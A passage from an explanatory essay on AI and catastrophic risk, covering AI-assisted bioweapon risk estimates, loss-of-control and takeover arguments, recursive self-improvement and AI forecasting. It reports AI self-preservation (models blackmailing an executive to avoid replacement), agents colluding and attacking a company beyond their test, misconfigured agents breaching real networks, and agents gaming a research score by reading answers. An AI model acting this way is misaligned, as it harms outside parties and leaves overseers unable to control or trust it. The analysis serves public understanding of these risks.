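The total risk rises from about 0.16% to 1.1% a year. Righetti's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every factor, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, he puts expected deaths at about 50,000 a year.

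Before the change, trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk, even though they are the smallest group. In the AI scenario, science and engineering graduates account for 60% of the risk. Part of the increase comes from the assumption that more people would try, which can't be checked by testing an AI model. Without that assumption, the total risk would be about 0.7%.

Some of the weakest evidence concerns intent. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Few people want to carry out such attacks, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. With so few past cases, an estimate of 0.03 attempts per million people is largely a matter of judgement. Experts also disagree about whether any known virus design could start an epidemic today.

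Righetti gives very wide ranges to reflect these doubts. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% a year, which is also his central estimate for the present, to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read his draft first, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. The model leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and accidents, so it covers only part of the risk from engineered pathogens.

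### Novices in a real laboratory

Righetti also co-authored the largest trial of whether AI gives novices practical skill, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

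Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

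Other results suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

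The trial says more about Righetti's scenario than its wide interval suggests. That scenario requires a gain of ten percentage points, and a standard calculation from the counts of four and five puts the difference between about 10 points lower and 7 points higher. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of his threshold, at least on these tasks and in eight weeks. (His threshold concerns graduates who have three months, whereas most of the participants were undergraduates.)

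The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would succeed. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if other steps still stop most attacks.

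### Why knowledge didn't become skill

AI helps novices much more on a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on parts of the Virology Capabilities Test and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Novices evidently failed to get or recognise many of the correct answers the models could give.

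One explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models also often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

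If wrong advice was a major obstacle, better models will reduce it, whereas a lack of manual skill may take longer to overcome. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Their judgement draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, but it is not a substitute for a trial.

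No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in one, and 11% in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved on standard tests faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. In the trial, Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants completed the steps separately. A real attacker would have to arrange everything and join the steps together, so a high success rate in a trial would not mean that the same share of people could carry out an attack.

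Evidence on how much AI helps experts is also incomplete. Trained biologists can ask better questions and spot bad answers, and they account for most of the present risk in Righetti's model. Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on written exercises about dangerous biology for its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of experts doing laboratory work.

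### The companies' biological thresholds

AI companies have to choose safeguards before this evidence is complete. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Its Critical level includes models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic has also used separate thresholds for models that could help people with basic technical training and models that could help more capable groups.

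In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for novices. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability. Google also increased its precautions that year, Hindustan Times reports. All three acted because they could not rule out the danger, which is a much lower standard than showing that it exists.

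Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Claude Opus 4, found no clear uplift. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because the trial could not rule out a gain of two and a half times, and a company that waits for certainty may give millions of people a dangerous model in the meantime. Righetti calculates that the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in his AI scenario are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage. He argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and justify targeted safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, which would preserve AI's benefits for medicine.

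### Screening orders and finding outbreaks

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can help stop an attack because customers usually have to order it from them. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Many companies already do this, but some don't.

AI can help people evade this check or improve it. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, without making any of them, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They then worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A software update can spread quickly, but it has no effect at companies that don't screen orders, so this defence also depends on rules. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a central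 AI system that would examine orders before companies fill them, along with licences for sensitive laboratory equipment.

If prevention fails, early detection gives more time to respond. Most tests look for one particular pathogen, but metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as wastewater from a city or an aircraft, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier will have infected only an eighth as many people by the time it is detected.

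AI can sort through the millions of sequences in each wastewater or air sample and flag the ones that look new or altered. But if a city collects samples once a week and takes three days to process them, faster analysis may save only a few hours. The Belfer Center's proposals therefore include money for more monitoring, with better coverage of rural areas, as well as an AI system that combines the results with hospital reports. Officials also have to be willing to act on an uncertain warning.

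### How much faster could a vaccine arrive?

Vaccine design, the step that people most often expect AI to accelerate, was already fast in the COVID-19 pandemic. Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised it 340 days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine in 2020 | Days | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
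|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | Very little | Very little |
| First doses, up to the first volunteer | 63 | Production planning and quality checks | Making and testing the doses |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large trial | 133 | Choosing a dose and analysing results | Immune responses and side effects |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 112 | Choosing places where the disease is spreading | Waiting for enough participants to fall ill |
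| Final data and authorisation | 32 | Preparing and checking documents | Safety follow-up and regulators' decisions |

Even designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of this time. The large trial had about 30,000 participants, and its first results had to wait until 95 of them caught COVID-19, which more computing power would not have sped up.

AI could help more with a less familiar pathogen than this example suggests. Moderna moved so quickly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target. Scientists have tried for four decades to design an effective HIV vaccine without success, so for a virus like that, better design could matter more than anything else in the table. AI could also help scientists do some of the slow work before an outbreak, by developing and testing vaccines for whole families of viruses.

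Manufacturing and delivery also limit how quickly vaccines reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI can forecast demand and plan routes, but governments still need production lines, refrigerators and health workers, and people must be willing to take the vaccine.

Some governments are funding AI for biological defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Faster discovery will save the most time in a pandemic if governments have already paid for the trial networks and factories needed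 to turn a design into doses.

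## What catastrophic risks come from AI systems themselves?

AI systems could themselves cause a catastrophe that nobody chose. With engineered pandemics and most cyberattacks, by contrast, a person decides to do harm or makes a mistake, and AI makes the result worse.

### From tool to actor

An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take one that nobody asked for, whereas a drug that sharpens a chemist's mind leaves those decisions to her. Automating cognition can therefore add AI agents to the existing threats from states, terrorists and careless scientists. A "goal" here is just an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, so the agent needn't be conscious or hostile.

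*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Science, 2024) lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI separately from malicious use. If training gives an AI system an unwanted goal, all of its thousands of copies share that goal. An enhanced person could also become dangerous, but she would be one person, and the police could arrest her.

### The argument for loss of control

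People lose control of AI systems when they can no longer correct them or shut them down. The argument that this could happen has six steps, each open to a serious objection.

1. Developers will build agents that plan and act better than people in most fields. However, AI is still weak at work that calls for judgement, and skill at programming may not bring skill at politics or strategy.
2. Some agents will have goals that their developers didn't intend, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Critics reply that language models absorb ordinary human norms from the text they learn from, and that developers can correct faults as they find them.
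3. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since it can't finish its work otherwise. This reasoning fits an agent that pursues one goal without limit. It may not apply to an agent with a short task and a trained habit of accepting correction.
4. A capable enough agent could hide what it is doing from the people who monitor it. But developers can also use other AI systems as monitors, and a conspiracy fails if one of them reports it.
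5. Developers will use such agents anyway, because rivals will overtake any company that waits. Against this, smaller failures will probably come first and frighten companies and governments into acting.
6. The agents could then gain so much power that people never recover control. Yet AI runs on computers that need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, and intelligence alone supplies none of these.

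In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave six similar steps probabilities ranging from 40% to 95%, which multiplied to about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised that estimate to more than 10% a year later. The product is very sensitive to the inputs. Giving each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, produces 53%, while giving each a 50% chance produces 1.6%.

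Researchers can test some of the steps in a laboratory. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in invented office scenarios, and some of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The behaviour is therefore possible, but the scenarios left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the experiment can't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

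In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

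This is good evidence that agents can take serious unauthorised action in pursuit of a narrow aim. It also weakens the hope that AI systems will expose each other's misconduct, at least when they come from the same developer. Human oversight was also slow. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely cause until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

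The attack is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Trying to understand a scoring system is very different from seeking lasting power, and the test had already assigned the agents hacking tasks. Breaking into a software company is also far easier than controlling weapons or factories, or continuing to run without a developer's computers.

That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. An agent that mistakes a real network for part of a test can do harm without any hidden goal. Both companies paused some of their work after these incidents, which fits the view that smaller failures prompt people to act.

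The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Developers have since released considerably more capable models. The incidents make the risk of unauthorised action harder to dismiss, but they provide little evidence that today's agents could keep power against determined opposition.

### Takeover, disempowerment and concentrated power

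A sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's wishes, is close to a pure step risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a version in which an AI system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. It might then attack infrastructure or help someone build weapons.

People could also lose control without any AI system disobeying them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on workers' taxes and on citizens to staff its army and offices has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies supplied the revenue and AI systems did the work, that reason would weaken. Citizens might still vote, but withholding their labour would no longer have any effect.

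Each step on this path can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that ignores AI advice makes worse decisions. Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to resist. For example, people with less income have less influence over the politicians who could protect it.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people who still own companies and control governments could insist on a share of the wealth. Obedient AI could help them by explaining their options and representing their interests. The argument therefore depends on people failing to coordinate while they still have the power to. Such a failure is plausible because there may never be one clear moment to object, but it is a prediction about politics as much as about AI.

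A small group could also use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army or civil service of obedient AI systems would remove this check. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that AI could give totalitarian states military and economic advantages and much greater powers of surveillance and persuasion. It also warns that surveillance introduced to stop dangerous uses of AI could be used for other purposes, which is a problem for the remedies Bostrom proposed for a vulnerable world.

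*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and concentration of power as separate challenges. The distinction matters because solving one can worsen the other. Training AI to reliably obey its operators would make a takeover less likely but would also make AI more useful to a would-be dictator. The main protection against such a dictator is that rivals usually have AI nearly as good, and this protection would disappear if one group's AI became far better than the rest.

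### When AI improves AI

One way to pull far ahead would be to use AI to build better AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see researchers' current use of AI as the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, while others think it is more like replacing paper with spreadsheets.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what would make the loop self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so even if research is fully automated, each improvement has to contribute enough to the next one to overcome the added difficulty.

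They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form,

loop strength = *r* × *u* × 6.5

Algorithms become more efficient when they reach the same capability with less computing. *r* is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, and *u* is the fraction by which one extra index point raises research effort. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data, in which 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the loop strength is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

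Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if each index point raises research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers believed that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points added since early 2025, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

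At 9%, the loop strength is about 0.56, so an initial efficiency gain of 1% leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI can therefore greatly speed up its own development without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

The conclusion is less secure than the single figure makes it look, because Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that efficiency grows 3.5-fold or even tenfold a year. The table shows the same calculation with these estimates, keeping growth in research inputs at threefold.

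| Yearly growth in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | Loop strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI makes staff twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the combination of the highest growth estimate and the fourfold productivity gain passes the threshold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also believe the gain per point has been increasing, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise.

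A shortage of chips could also weaken the loop. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If AI proposes ideas faster than the available chips can test them, more intelligence will help less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues, however, that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, so software progress might keep the loop going even with a fixed supply of hardware.

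Easy improvements may run out too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many experts think it can reach only the low ones, the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They added little to the large improvements people had already made.

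On 28 September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others in a much more urgent warning. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on the most advanced AI. Years of progress might then take months or less. They fear that people would have little oversight of the research, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

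Part of the researchers' evidence is Anthropic's report that by August AI was completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If people still have to do the other 74% at their old pace, even instant completion of the 26% would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, so the rapid increase is more worrying than the current share. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says the researchers also accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could prevent an intelligence explosion.

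The warning is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, which concerns the strength of the loop so far. Cunningham and colleagues also define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time, whereas the September paper defines it as years of progress compressed into months. Even if progress later slowed, such a burst could leave too little time to make the new systems safe. It would also magnify small leads. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth 30 months at the old pace.

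Governments might not notice in time that AI self-improvement has crossed a critical threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, and finds that this number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, so benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it has passed 1.

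### Could AI kill everyone?

Even a very capable AI system would need some physical means of causing extinction. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined possible means in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

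| Method | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
| Pathogens | Can't be ruled out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide chemical production on an enormous scale |

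Extinction is an extremely demanding standard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's warning that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. Combining methods could also kill people whom one method alone would miss.

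Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. They thought that someone might build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, but that extinction would not happen by accident.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects to RAND's study on the grounds that AI could first take control of the world, after which it could build whatever machines it needed and would have no reason to hurry. This criticism is fair, since the obstacles RAND identifies are largely people who are still free to notice and resist. But the dispute then becomes whether AI could take control at all, which the study did not try to settle.

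RAND's finding about nuclear weapons also offers limited reassurance because it concerns extinction. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would still be a global catastrophe by any common definition, and an AI system could help start one even if killing people were not its goal.

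## Can these technologies improve the management of catastrophic risks?

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a superintelligent system with the right goals could help humanity overcome other existential risks, while one with the wrong goals could end humanity. He thought the greatest danger was that people would decide too early that they understood AI.

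He also compared strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy works even if only one capable, well-funded group pursues it. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous one needs practically everyone to. Speeding up a helpful technology is usually a local strategy. Slowing down a harmful one is majoritarian, and giving it up tends to require unanimity. In 2008 there were few helpful AI tools to speed up, but there are many now.

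### Bringing useful tools forward

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply similar reasoning to present-day AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some of the tools they want would improve people's judgement, for example by forecasting events or checking facts. Others would help rivals negotiate agreements and verify that everyone keeps them. The rest, such as automated AI safety research, would target particular dangers.

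They don't expect to advance any tool by decades, because companies will eventually build whatever sells. But when AI is improving quickly, even a few months could change the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose AI that can design some attack arrives in March, and AI that can block it arrives in May. Bringing the defensive tool forward by three months would remove the two months without protection.

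Work on a tool can begin before AI models are good enough to run it. A team could collect examples of serious errors in past decisions, which developers could later use to train a system that catches such errors. It could also write tests for negotiation tools, or persuade an AI company to set aside computing power for safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on this work. The number is only their judgement, but the market seems likely to neglect some of these tools. Hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, according to a co-founder of one forecasting company in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and a fund has little reason to pay for a forecast about a pandemic in 2050.

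Building these tools could speed up AI in general, including the dangerous parts, but Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the tool. For example, a negotiation assistant contributes almost nothing to core AI research. It might add to the hype that attracts investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect on AI progress is probably tiny.

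Automated safety research is a harder case, because the same methods could help automate research on capabilities. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the extra preparation the world would gain if AI as a whole arrived later. This comparison is sensible, but nobody can measure either quantity. Someone who thinks each month of delay is very valuable could reasonably reject a tool that someone else would fund.

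### Forecasters that cost a few dollars

Within risk management, AI has the clearest record in forecasting. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

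ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably done so, slightly sooner than projected. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

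The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, and the institute has had to extrapolate from their answers ever since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also admits that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

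It is also unclear how much of the AI's skill depends on seeing market prices, which matters because most catastrophic risks have no well-informed market price. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and many entrants can see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they were shown. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. With the price they scored 68.1, while copying it would have earned 70.9.

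Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent contest in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of the ten best bots, as a team, against ten professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
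| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The contests are also small. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the spring comparison with humans used 99 questions, and that the contest's typical topics included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

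In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that its developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The lower price may matter more than the accuracy, because a health ministry that could once afford a dozen good forecasts a year can now ask thousands of questions and repeat them every morning.

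But these contests barely test forecasts of rare events such as catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year. A forecaster who says 0.1% has understated it tenfold, but the expected penalty for this error is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The score gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times as large. A forecaster could therefore rank first and still be badly wrong about the risks that matter most.

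Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a good score also doesn't guarantee good conditional forecasts or an understanding of cause. Planners need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an outbreak is to spread if a government closes its schools. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead planners about cause. Outbreaks could be more common after governments stockpile medicine, for example, because governments may stockpile when they already see an outbreak coming. To test whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using a strategy game similar to Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

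Forecasts over decades remain almost untested because their results take so long to arrive. Forecasts about AI have a poor record, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI forecasters to plan for AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which the same article cites as another underestimate.

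### Storms and asteroids

Weather forecasting has improved in much the same way, with far more past cases to learn from. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, which was trained on four decades of weather data, beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures its developers compared. It produced a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip. The European centre that runs the other system put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025. Cheap forecasts like these could help poorer countries prepare for floods and failed harvests without having to buy a supercomputer.

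AI models' reliance on past data is a weakness when the danger is unprecedented. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed every strong hurricane from an AI weather model's training data and found that it consistently underestimated the strongest ones. It did better when the training data included strong storms from a different ocean. This suggests that the model could apply what it had learned in one region to another, but couldn't extrapolate to storms stronger than any in its training data. After a supereruption, with ash and sulphur in the upper atmosphere, I expect physics-based models would be safer to rely on.

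Software is also finding asteroids that astronomers had photographed without noticing. A survey telescope normally needed four sightings in one night to confirm a new object. In 2023 a program called HelioLinc3D, which links sightings from different nights, found an asteroid about 180 metres across in old images, even though the telescope had never sighted it four times in one night. The gain in safety is small, because asteroids of that size hit Earth only once in many thousands of years.

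### Can a machine help people agree?

Forecasts and warnings don't help much if the people who receive them can't agree on what to do. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a mediator from a language model. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether Britain should lower its voting age. The model drafted several statements that the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them, and gave the group the one it expected to rank highest overall. The members criticised this statement, and the model used their criticisms to revise it.

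Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest margin, and rated them as clearer and fairer. Group members' views also moved closer together. But the participants were members of the British public who had nothing at stake and didn't have to carry out what they endorsed. The larger practical difference is that a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

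In later work on a real conflict, Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) used AI and online dialogues with 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024 to develop joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. That is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders are the easiest members of either society to bring together, and neither government was bound by the outcome.

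Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review experiments which suggest that a group's performance depends more on how its members interact than on how intelligent they are. For example, groups did better when everyone spoke for roughly equal amounts of time. If that holds for cabinets and crisis teams, a tool that draws out quiet experts could help more than one that makes a minister slightly smarter.

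Nuclear rivals usually understand each other's position well enough. They fail to agree because their interests conflict or because each suspects the other will cheat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could serve as an arms inspector that reports violations without leaking other secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect a system the other had built. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion, and that better coordination could help a small group hold on to power.

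### Automating safety research

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do safety research of their own. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score for each method was

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

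where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the method has recovered 70% of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, which on its face is a much better result.

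However, the agents worked about 800 hours in total, compared with 112 for two people working seven eight-hour days, and they could submit one idea after another for scoring. Their best method recovered only 47% of the gap when Anthropic applied it to programming tasks, and it did not clearly improve the training of a full-sized Claude model. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as running code to read off the right answers.

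The comparison is even weaker evidence about the rest of safety research. Anthropic chose this problem partly because a computer can score the results. Nobody has a set of known correct answers for whether a model is hiding its goals, so agents working on that question could produce hundreds of persuasive papers and leave people no surer than before. Progress would then be limited by how fast people could check the work. Still, the experiment suggests that once researchers can score work on part of the safety problem this way, that work may become very fast and very cheap.

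### Emissions saved and electricity used

AI's effect on climate change depends on whether it prevents more emissions than it causes. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the agency expected to rise to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very quickly.

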